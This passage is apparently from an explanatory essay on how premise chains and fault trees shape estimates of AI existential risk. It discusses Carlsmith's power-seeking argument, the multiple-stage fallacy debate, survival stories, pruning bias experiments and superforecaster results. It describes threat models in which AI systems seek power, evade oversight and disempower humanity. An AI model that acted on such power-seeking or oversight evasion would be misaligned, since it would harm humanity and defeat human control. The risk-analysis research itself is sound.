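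Premise 3 does worst among the premises that describe the world. Nobody can measure how hard it is to build a system that behaves safely in every situation it will meet, because many of those situations arise only after deployment. Premise 3 also shares a cause with premise 4. Thorstad observes that the leading arguments for both rely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with a wide range of goals will pursue power because it helps achieve them. If power is useful for nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that is safe to give an AI system (premise 3), and a system with the wrong goal is likely to seek power (premise 4).

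Thorstad rejects the version of the thesis that the argument depends on, which is that AI systems would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

A modeller could split premises 3 and 4 by AND, so that each contains this strong form of instrumental convergence and one other event. The cut set would then have seven members instead of eight, because the two premises share one. The shared event matters more for the probabilities than for the count. A reader persuaded by Thorstad should lower the probabilities of premises 3 and 4 together, and probably that of premise 5 too, but the six-box tree has no box for the claim that connects them.

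Premise 6 comes closest to independence but isn't fully independent, because AI systems with partly good aims might create a better future than systems with wholly bad ones. It does badly on the other tests because it is a value judgement. The reasons Thorstad lists for denying it include the view that the world is no better for containing people who would otherwise never have existed, and the possibility that our replacements would be wiser than we are. No company or regulator can change whether those views are correct. It would be simpler to make human disempowerment the top event and leave readers to judge how bad it would be. The order would then be 5, and the probability would rise from 5.1% to 5.4%.

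## The dispute over whether premise chains describe real stages

Splitting and merging Carlsmith's premises left his total at 5.1% because the probabilities of the parts always multiplied to the probability of the whole. If people estimate each premise afresh, their probabilities may not multiply to the same total. Critics of premise chains argue that the resulting errors tend to lower the total as the number of premises grows.

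### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages, which *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, lists as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying 50% six times gives 1 in 64, or just under 2%.

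By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out on Facebook that Silver's figures now implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave 74%. He called the error the multiple-stage fallacy and divided it into three parts.

The most important mistake is failing to condition on the earlier stages. The probability of a late stage should assume that Trump has already passed the earlier ones, in which case he is probably a stronger candidate than Silver had in mind. Yudkowsky adds that people who know this rule still find it hard to follow, because imagining four victories changes their minds less than seeing them would.

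An invented model shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Trump is a strong candidate, who passes each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is a weak one, who passes each with probability 0.4. His chance of passing any one stage, considered alone, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as Silver's figure. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong.

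| Stage | Chance of passing, considered alone | Chance of passing, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Product | 1.6% | 11% |

A forecaster could therefore be right about every stage considered alone and still put the total too low by a factor of seven. In this model, a candidate who has passed four stages has a 72% chance of passing the other two. (The closeness to the market's 74% is luck.)

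Trump's victory alone is weak evidence against Silver's forecast. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable. The market price in March is better evidence because it bears directly on the conditional probabilities of the last two stages.

Another part of the fallacy is reluctance to give high probabilities. Yudkowsky reads the market price as roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and then an 80% chance that he would win at the convention. Without a market price to cite, a forecaster might have avoided such figures for fear of sounding overconfident. But someone who never assigns any stage more than 80% can't give six stages a total above about 26%, or ten stages a total above about 11%. Caution at each stage therefore produces an extreme final estimate, and a motivated sceptic can lower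 it further by listing more stages.

The remaining part is ignoring alternative routes to the outcome. If the outcome can happen without a stage, multiplying by that stage's probability makes the total too low. Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

### Whether it is a fallacy

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were already conditional, and that he had included only one route to success because he thought it was much more likely than the others. He also denied being a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had set a probability at which he would sign up.

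He defends the method by arguing that people estimating something large and uncertain have little else to go on. Listing the steps makes them think each one through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting plans to go more smoothly than they do.

One reader of the exchange still suspected that Kaufman had not conditioned the later probabilities on the earlier steps succeeding. Kaufman's list had about thirty probabilities, and the early ones implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. The reader argued that if this did happen, one plausible explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop revival technology. Kaufman may have allowed for this, but adjusting thirty probabilities for one another by hand is very hard.

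Nobody in this dispute has refuted the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities, so the error must lie in the inputs or in treating an optional stage as required. The name "multiple-stage fallacy" is therefore slightly misleading, because an argument can have many stages without either error, though longer chains give people more opportunities to make them.

In 2016 there was little evidence on how often people do so. Kaufman wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy, and two cases picked by a critic can't establish a failure rate. On Kaufman's Facebook page, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is one person's recollection, but it counts against Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way.

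### Soares against Carlsmith

Carlsmith knew of the criticism when he published his argument, and he warns readers about all three parts of the fallacy. Readers may not update enough on the earlier premises. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises lower the total. Finally, the conclusion could be true even if a premise is false, which makes his total a lower bound on the risk he is estimating. For example, someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it didn't look attractive.

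He also warns of the opposite mistake, where an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how much the conclusion requires. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and "some things do actually require many conditional premises to be true".

Soares (2021) argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, the total probability tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it was mostly a product of the multi-step format.

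The coincidence is weak evidence, because almost any estimate that is low but not negligible would fall in that range. Carlsmith's six probabilities also vary from 0.40 to 0.95, and he gives reasons for them. A better test is to see what happens when the two men use the same premises. Soares put his own probabilities on Carlsmith's three-premise version:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
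|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 0.35 | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale | 0.20 | 0.95 | 4.8 |
| Product | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The tree has order 3 in both columns, so order doesn't account for the 17-fold difference between the totals. Most of the gap comes from the last two premises. Soares expected little time between the first dangerous systems and disaster, and he doubted that governments would respond well to smaller accidents. He pointed to the response to COVID-19, a warning about pandemics that did far more damage than any AI accident so far. Carlsmith expected accidents to lead to more correction, and thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke an extreme worldwide backlash. Either man could change his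 view on these questions without adding or removing a premise.

However, the number of premises did affect Soares's own answer. When he quickly estimated all six, he gave 0.85, 1, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1, for a total of 69%. The longer version lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, and he suspected that he had not fully corrected for the fallacy himself. Carlsmith's two totals differ by only half a point, but he had tried to keep them consistent, so their agreement is weak evidence of what he would have estimated otherwise.

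Soares argued that few AI systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith conceded that damage on that scale and full disempowerment might be more closely correlated than his conditional probability for the fifth premise allowed, and said he had been thinking of revising that premise.

Carlsmith's general answer was that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness", which a good formulation should bring out. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone judging this prediction should break it into parts. When one underlying factor drives several stages, he would make that factor a premise. In Silver's case, the premise might be that Trump is a very effective campaigner, and a separate route would cover the possibility that he wins without being one.

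This is good advice, but it doesn't give an argument a true order. A modeller could merge the lightning, the shark and the lottery into one event, "a freak New Year", which would have order 1 and be just as improbable. The prediction seems to be conjunctive because each part could easily fail even if the others came true. A modeller can therefore test any premise chain by assuming the earlier premises and looking for a plausible way for the next one to be false. If there isn't one, the premise adds to the order but should hardly change the probability.

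### Multiplying the steps to safety

Carlsmith had also rewritten his argument in positive terms, so that readers who like to sound sceptical would not automatically mark down the chance of catastrophe. In this version humanity is safe if advanced AI isn't feasible, if safe systems aren't much harder to build, or if dangerous ones don't disempower humans, which gives about a 95% chance of safety. Soares replied that this keeps the same structure. If there are six ways to be safe, and each is given even odds if the earlier ones fail, the chance of safety is 63 in 64. He feared that the final number depended on "which side gets the conjunctions".

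To show what the reverse would look like, he wrote an argument in which humanity needs three things to survive until 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. Illustrative probabilities of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.60 multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions hold. Suppose the probability that all three hold is 22.5%, and that humanity always survives when they do and survives 30% of the time when they don't. The probability of survival is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30, or about 46%, roughly twice the original 22.5%. An argument for doom can therefore also leave out alternative routes, in this case routes to safety.

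Splitting an outcome into many steps can also exploit people's reluctance to give high probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a safe outcome is 0.9, and a pessimist divides safety into 24 steps that must all succeed. A probability of 0.95 for each step sounds generous, but 0.95^24 is only 0.29, which puts the chance of doom at 71%. Each step would need a probability of about 0.996 to produce the correct 0.9. Few people would be comfortable giving 0.996 for all 24 steps, although they might readily give 0.9 for the overall outcome.

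Soares later made an argument of this form in earnest. Writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he put the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90% and listed more than a dozen things that need to go right. For example, the world has to give some cautious organization enough time, researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers have to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under pressure. As a fault tree, the list is an OR gate over the failures, so each failure is a cut set of order 1.

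He anticipated the charge that this was the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and agreed that the items are correlated, chiefly through humanity's general competence, since a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He concluded that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, and that listing more problems could not push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This correction is right in principle, and it means that the 90% figure rests mainly on his low opinion of that competence, for which he again cites COVID-19, and that the length of the list adds little.

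He acknowledges that the list isn't a pure OR gate either. A sufficiently good technical solution might remove the need for global coordination, in which case a coordination failure causes ruin only if the technical work also falls short, and the two failures form a cut set of order 2. A reader, titotal, pointed out that the post also assumes an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity, which titotal considered quite unlikely. If we add that assumption as an event, every cut set gains a member, and those of order 1 become order 2. Carlsmith's warning about compressed arguments applies here, since the short version left unstated a premise that a critic disputed.

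The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) offers some support for the missing premise. It argues that AI capable of science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. This puts an OR gate under the claim that AI outperforms humans, which makes that claim harder to deny, but the further step from outperforming humans to defeating them remains.

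### When doom and safety both need many things

The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* presents Carlsmith's model as an example of the conjunctive type and Soares's as an example of the disjunctive type. It calls both types simplifications, since a real disaster can combine them.

In trees that mix gates, "doom needs six things" and "safety needs many things" can both be true. Suppose a company has six safeguards, each with ten possible flaws, and any one flaw defeats its safeguard. Catastrophe requires all six safeguards to fail. The tree is an AND gate over six OR gates:

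- Every minimal cut set contains six flaws, one from each safeguard, so the order is 6.
- Every minimal path set contains ten flaws, all from the same safeguard. To guarantee safety, the company has to avoid all ten.

An optimist can truthfully say that catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and a pessimist that avoiding it requires ten things to go right. Neither statement gives the probability of catastrophe. If the sixty flaws are independent and each has a probability of 0.1, any particular combination of six has a one-in-a-million chance. But there are a million such combinations, and the chance of catastrophe is 7.6%. That chance rises to 51% if each flaw has a probability of 0.2.

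The optimist and the pessimist still need to work out whether a false premise in an argument for doom closes every route to doom or only the one the argument describes. They also need to know whether a failed step towards safety puts safety out of reach or whether something else could make up for it. They can investigate both questions without agreeing on how many events to list.

Carlsmith and Soares disagree less on this question than their total probabilities suggest. Carlsmith thinks that almost any story of AI catastrophe involves enormous damage and then disempowerment, and that most involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He doubts that routes outside his premises account for close to half of the risk. Soares also expects some catastrophes to fall outside the premises, mostly through accidental deployment, but his 77% estimate excludes them.

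### Two premises or four failed survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), describe the same risk in two ways. They begin with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss of humans' ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. Then they list four "survival stories" in which one of the premises turns out to be false:

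- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would destroy humanity.

Doom requires all four survival stories to fail. The first premise holds only if both plateau stories fail, and the second holds only if both alignment and oversight fail. Using these four failures as basic events instead of the two premises raises the cut-set order from 2 to 4, with no change in the facts.

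The philosopher Leonard Dung, a critic, suggested a further story, in which aligned AI systems hold misaligned ones in check. In their published replies, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they are happy to include it as a fifth. The table shows the order under each description, the total probability if every event has even odds once the earlier ones have occurred, and the probability each event would need to keep the total at 6.25%.

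| Description | Order | Probability of doom at even odds | Probability per event for a total of 6.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | 1 | 50% | 6.25% |
| Two premises | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| Four failed survival stories | 4 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Five failed survival stories | 5 | 3.1% | 57% |

Cappelen and colleagues use the 6.25% to argue that even a moderate optimist should take the risk seriously. The same even odds give 25% if the optimist thinks in premises and 3.1% if the list includes Dung's story. A reader who answers "about fifty-fifty" to each question should therefore try more than one set of questions before trusting the total.

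Their other argument depends less on the format. Someone who thinks there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge can keep the risk of doom under 5% only by assuming at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will save humanity. This argument uses only two numbers, and a reader can ask directly whether such confidence is justified.

Definition partly settles whether a survival story blocks every route to doom. Cappelen and colleagues count a technical plateau only if it rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, whether by its own choice or in the hands of terrorists. They count a ban only if it protects humanity for thousands of years. One success is therefore enough, but an ordinary ban or alignment technique would not count as one. Carlsmith's premises aren't defined by whether humanity survives, so it is a factual question whether catastrophe could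 still happen if one were false.

The four failures may also share causes. Cappelen and colleagues note that strategic conflict between humans and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder. If severe conflict were enough to defeat both, then the conflict and the failures of the two plateaus would form a cut set of order 3. They also describe a scenario in which the early success of oversight causes the cultural plateau to fail. A safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because no disaster happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the technology and destroys humanity.

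Dung argues from the missing fifth story that a list of survival stories that leaves one out makes doom look too likely, and so gives an upper bound on its probability. A model like Carlsmith's, which leaves out routes to doom, gives a lower bound. Dung proposes using the two kinds of model together. Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much, especially if "oversight" is broad enough to include AI systems that supervise other AI systems. That reading largely merges the fifth story back into the fourth and returns the order to 4. They describe their taxonomy as "conceptual engineering" and don't regard it as uniquely correct.

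Both bounds hold only if the probabilities are right. Cappelen and colleagues' examples run from 81% down to 0.01%. The 81% is the top of the range for a hesitant pessimist, who gives each survival story between a 5% and a 25% chance of success, and the 0.01% is for a strong optimist, who gives each a 90% chance. The optimist's upper bound is about 500 times smaller than Carlsmith's lower bound of 5%, even though Carlsmith's covers a much shorter period. Adding missing routes to catastrophe would raise Carlsmith's figure and adding missing survival stories would lower the optimist's, so neither could reconcile the two.

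## Experiments on how a fault tree's layout changes judged probabilities

The dispute over premise chains depends partly on the claim that people give different probabilities when someone divides the same outcome differently. Psychologists were testing claims like this decades before anyone applied them to AI, and one early experiment used a fault tree.

### The car that fails to start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), showed college students and garage mechanics a fault tree for the event "a car fails to start". Versions of the tree had between four and eight branches. The full version had the seven branches in the table below. Most of these listed more specific causes, such as lights left on or cold weather under the battery branch. The subjects imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many delays each branch caused.

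Two groups of students saw a "pruned" tree instead, with three branches missing but "all other problems" still there. Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved those causes into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
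| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5% | missing | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | missing | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1% | missing | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| *All other problems, with the missing branches added* | | *46.8%* | *61.1%* |

This failure to move the missing share into "other" became known as pruning bias. Students who saw the first pruned tree moved almost none of it. Scaling up the full-tree figures for the four remaining branches to total 100% gives 43.2% for the battery, 31.6% for fuel, 12.4% for the engine and 12.8% for everything else. The students' answers were all within about one percentage point of these, as though the other three branches didn't exist. Students who saw the second pruned tree did a little better, perhaps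 because the battery is hard to forget. They gave "other" 22.7%, compared with 16.7% from scaling up, but this was still far short of 61.1%.

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. The thirteen who saw the full tree gave "other" 6.0%, and the sixteen who saw the first pruned tree gave it 21.5%. Moving all of the pruned branches' probability to "other" would have given the correct figure of 44.1%, while scaling up the remaining branches in proportion would have given only 9.7%. The mechanics went about a third of the way from 9.7% to the correct figure, and students with the same tree went almost none of the way. Slovic and his co-authors call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a bit harsh given that difference. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about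 a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

The "correct" figures come from other people's answers to the full tree, not from garage records, so the experiment shows that the groups gave inconsistent answers but not which group was more accurate.

Fischhoff and his co-authors also found that adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, but showing one branch as two made it seem more important. In a second study, which replicated the pruning result, participants also estimated the probability that the car would fail to start for any reason. Those who saw a pruned tree gave lower estimates than those who saw the full one. This is the most worrying result for AI models, because it concerns the judged probability of the top event itself and not just how people divide that probability among causes.

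But none of these changes altered the cut-set order. A failure in any one branch is enough to stop the car, so at the level of the branches, every cut set in every version has order 1.

Leaving an event out of a tree with AND gates can change the cut-set order, and Slovic and colleagues mention a case where the omission would have mattered. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for the safety systems ran too close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. A tree with five boxes for separate cooling failures gives an order of 5. Adding a box for the fire lowers the order to 1, just as adding a box for the false log that misled both reviewers lowers the order in that example. Mechanics didn't notice when the ignition system was left out of a diagram, so readers of the five-box tree probably wouldn't notice that the fire was missing.

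### Forgetting, ambiguity or trust

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for pruning bias. The first is availability, meaning that people judge a cause's probability by how easily it comes to mind, and causes missing from the page don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity. A corroded cable could count as a battery problem or a starting-system problem, so someone who sees no branch for the starting system may put it under the battery instead of "other". The third is credibility. People might assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes, which would make it reasonable to give "other" a low probability.

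Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the tree's cover story was. Separately, to isolate availability, they observed which causes people came up with, and to measure ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity added to it wherever a tree's designer couldn't define the causes or categories clearly. Credibility explained none of the bias, even though the subjects had firm ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain.

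The explanations call for different remedies. Forgetting seems to be the main problem, so having readers list their own causes before they see the tree should help more than warning them that the tree might be incomplete. A warning would be enough if the problem were trust. Ambiguity is probably worse for AI than for cars, since even specialists could disagree about whether an incident belongs under "training failed" or "monitoring failed".

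### Unpacking a description

Pruning removes items from a list. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) studied the reverse, which they call unpacking. For example, people give a higher probability to a death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to one from "natural causes", although the two phrases cover the same deaths.

In support theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Let H be the hypothesis in question, A the alternative, and s the support for a description, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of H is then

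P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Unpacking a description generally increases its support. Suppose a reader's support for "an AI catastrophe" is 2 and for "no catastrophe" is 8, which gives a probability of 2/10, or 20%. If someone unpacks the first description into catastrophes from misuse, from loss of control and from anything else, its support might rise to 3, and the probability becomes 3/11, or 27%. If someone instead unpacks "no catastrophe" into a technical plateau, a ban and successful alignment, its support might rise to 12, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 2/14, or 14%. (The numbers are invented, but the directions are what Tversky and Koehler found.)

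Tversky and Koehler tested whether the effect arises because people take a listed cause as a hint from the experimenter that it matters. They had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The digit could not be a hint, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. They also found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities. The car experiment asked for frequencies ("how many of 100 delays"), so a tree that asks for probabilities might produce a larger bias.

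Unpacking matters for premise chains because Carlsmith's six premises also amount to a list of six ways catastrophe could fail to happen. According to support theory, a reader who sees the alternative unpacked this way should judge catastrophe less likely, even without multiplying the premises' probabilities.

The theory's formula requires the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, report experiments in which the total was higher in some cases and lower in others. People's estimates of the chance of doom and the chance of survival might therefore not add up to 100%, even before anyone splits either into steps.

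### Equal shares for whatever is on the list

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, offer a simpler explanation. People start by giving every event on the list the same probability, which Fox and Clemen call an "ignorance prior", and then adjust too little towards what they believe. Their answers therefore depend on how the analyst divides the possibilities. If you ask for the chance that next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, people tend to think of two cases, Sunday or not, and start from 1/2. If you ask for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven cases and start from 1/7.

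Fox and Clemen ran five studies. The first two found partition dependence for separate events and for continuous quantities. The third and fourth found less of it among people who knew more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, whose job includes eliciting probabilities from other people, also showed the bias. Giving a range instead of a single number doesn't seem to prevent it either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, and these also depended on the partition.

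The hottest-day example separates this explanation from Russo and Kolzow's. People know that a week has seven days and which day is Sunday, so neither availability nor ambiguity can account for the difference. But equal shares alone can't explain the car experiment. The pruned trees had four branches, so people should have started at 25% for "other" and moved up towards 46.8% or 61.1%. Instead, the students and the mechanics all ended up below 25%. They must have been adjusting towards a belief that was itself too low, presumably because they had forgotten the missing branches. Both mechanisms seem to be real, and a fault tree can trigger both.

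*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* combines them in one model, in which a judged probability is a weighted average of support and an equal share. If s is now the support for an event on a scale from 0 to 1, K the number of events on the list and w the weight on support, then

P = w × s + (1 − w) / K.

The model also suggests a way to reduce the bias. Suppose an analyst asks separately for the chance that some AI capability arrives by 2035 and by 2040. Each question has two possible outcomes, so the term (1 − w)/2 appears in both judged probabilities and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The difference depends only on the support for the years between.

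The model can also be applied to premise chains, although no one designed it for them. A premise is a yes-or-no question, so K is 2 and every answer moves towards 50%. Suppose w is 0.7, which is a guess, and six premises should each have a probability of 0.9, given the earlier ones. The probability of the conclusion should then be 0.9^6, or 53%. A person with this bias would give each premise 0.78, and the product would be 23%. The same person would say 52% if asked about the conclusion directly.

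This downward pull, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, depends on the premises being likely. If the right probability for each of the six should be only 0.3, the biased answer is 0.36, and the product comes out three times too high. Splitting an argument into more premises therefore favours the sceptic only when most of the premises are more likely than not, as four of Carlsmith's six are by his own estimates.

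A modeller can't remove the effect of layout by finding the one correct list of causes. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) points out that both human judges and the standard methods of probability assume a single, complete partition of what could happen, but in many practical problems people can reasonably dispute the partition or leave things out of it. Modellers of AI catastrophe also lack the thousands of past cases that a garage could use to check its list of reasons cars break down.

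### Judging whether everything happens

The trees and lists so far all used alternatives. Maya Bar-Hillel's experiments of 1973 also covered events that must all occur. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974), describe a study of hers in which people chose between bets on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble going back before the next draw. In the terms of a fault tree, the bets look like this:

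| Bet | Probability of winning | Minimal cut sets | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a red marble once; half are red | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Draw red seven times in a row; 90% are red | 48% | 1 | 7 |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries; 10% are red | 52% | 7 | 1 |

Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, even though the third was the most likely to win and the second the least. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust enough for the other six draws. They expect the same error to make people too confident about plans, which need every step to succeed, and not worried enough about complex systems such as reactors, in which any of many parts can fail.

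Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked for numbers instead of bets. People saw three spinners, like those in a board game, and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. The averages are close to those that Fischhoff quotes from Bar-Hillel and from an earlier study by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran:

| Chance of each of three events | Correct chance of all three | Cohen and colleagues, 1971 | Bar-Hillel, 1973 | Fischhoff, 1985 |
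|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 | | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.125 | 0.002 | | | 0.08 |

The probability that three events all happen can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one. Only 22% of the subjects followed this rule for all twelve sets of spinners, and 27% broke it for ten or more. Those who mostly followed it still gave the rarest combinations probabilities at least five times too high.

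Fischhoff also tried a version much closer to a risk model, in which a toxic landfill makes someone ill only if chemicals leak, the person is exposed to them, and the exposure causes illness. The estimates were about as bad as those for plain spinners, and it made little difference whether subjects judged the risk to themselves or to a stranger. Subjects made the opposite error when asked for the chance that at least one of twelve single spinners would stop in the black. They gave 67%, although their own estimates for the separate spinners implied 99.6%.

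These results contradict the expectation that long chains of premises make catastrophe look unlikely. A reader who sees six fairly high probabilities and estimates by feel the probability that all six premises hold will probably guess too high. People who write premise-chain arguments usually avoid this error by multiplying the probabilities, as Carlsmith did. Errors in combining the probabilities are separate from errors in assigning a probability to each premise. The two could partly cancel in a reader who skims the premises and forms an overall impression, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

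People tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of many events will happen. Readers who give a small probability to each entry in a long list of possible causes of ruin are therefore likely to put the total too low. On this evidence, a pessimist with such a list would do better to calculate the total for them.

Because the spinners are independent, these experiments don't test how well people condition each answer on the earlier premises, which is probably the hardest part of a premise chain.

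### How to test order itself

Two of these comparisons come close to a test of order. Fischhoff showed people the same small probabilities on one spinner and on three, and they judged the single spinner more accurately. He also cites a 1969 study by Slovic, in which people were much more willing to bet on four events that all had to occur, a bet of order 4, than on one event, though the two bets were equally good. The single event had probability p and each of the four had probability p^(1/4), so if p is 1/16, each of the four has a probability of 1/2.

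The experiments show that representation affects judgment, but they don't isolate the effect of order. If an outcome's probability stays the same, raising the order means raising the probability of each part. People who judged the higher-order outcome more likely may therefore have responded to seeing "1/2" instead of "1/16", and not to the number of events. The studies of trees and lists changed the number of alternatives and left the order at 1.

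A better experiment would use an event with a known frequency, such as a failure that happens in 5% of runs of a simulated company where a monitor checks an AI system's actions. Every participant would read the same full description of the company, then see one of nine trees of the failure, chosen at random. The trees would divide the failure into one, two or three kinds, and each kind into one, two or three steps. The failure occurs if any kind occurs, and a kind occurs only if all its steps happen. The table gives the number of basic events in each tree.

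| | 1 minimal cut set | 2 minimal cut sets | 3 minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Order 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Order 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The boxes would show no probabilities, so nobody could start from a high printed number. If order affects judgment, estimates of the 5% should differ between the top and bottom of each column. If people respond only to the number of boxes, the two three-box trees should get matching estimates, and so should the two six-box trees.

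Half the subjects would estimate the total probability directly. The other half would estimate the probability of each box, given the earlier steps, and the experimenters would combine the answers. Critics of premise chains should expect the second group's totals to fall as the order rises, while the conjunction studies suggest that the first group's might rise. A separate group could read only the sentence "three separate things have to go wrong" or "one thing has to go wrong", without seeing a tree, since most people encounter claims about order in that form. Because the true figure is 5%, the experimenters could also find out which layout produces the most accurate estimates.

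## Forecasts of AI risk made as a whole and premise by premise

Forecasters have made a rougher version of that comparison for AI catastrophe by estimating the risk both directly and in parts. The closest match is an exercise run by Good Judgment, a company that works with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Open Philanthropy, then Carlsmith's employer, paid $231,000 for the exercise, in which superforecasters estimated the probabilities of the six premises of his argument.

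In September 2022, ten superforecasters with AI expertise and eleven without it, each working alone, estimated the probability of each premise, given the earlier ones, and the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a shared platform, where the forecasters could challenge one another and others could join. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) gives the medians of everyone's final answers, from May 2023.

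| | Working alone, September 2022 | After discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced AI is feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Product of the six medians* | *0.9%* | *0.2%* |
| *Median of the overall estimates* | *0.3%* | *1%* |

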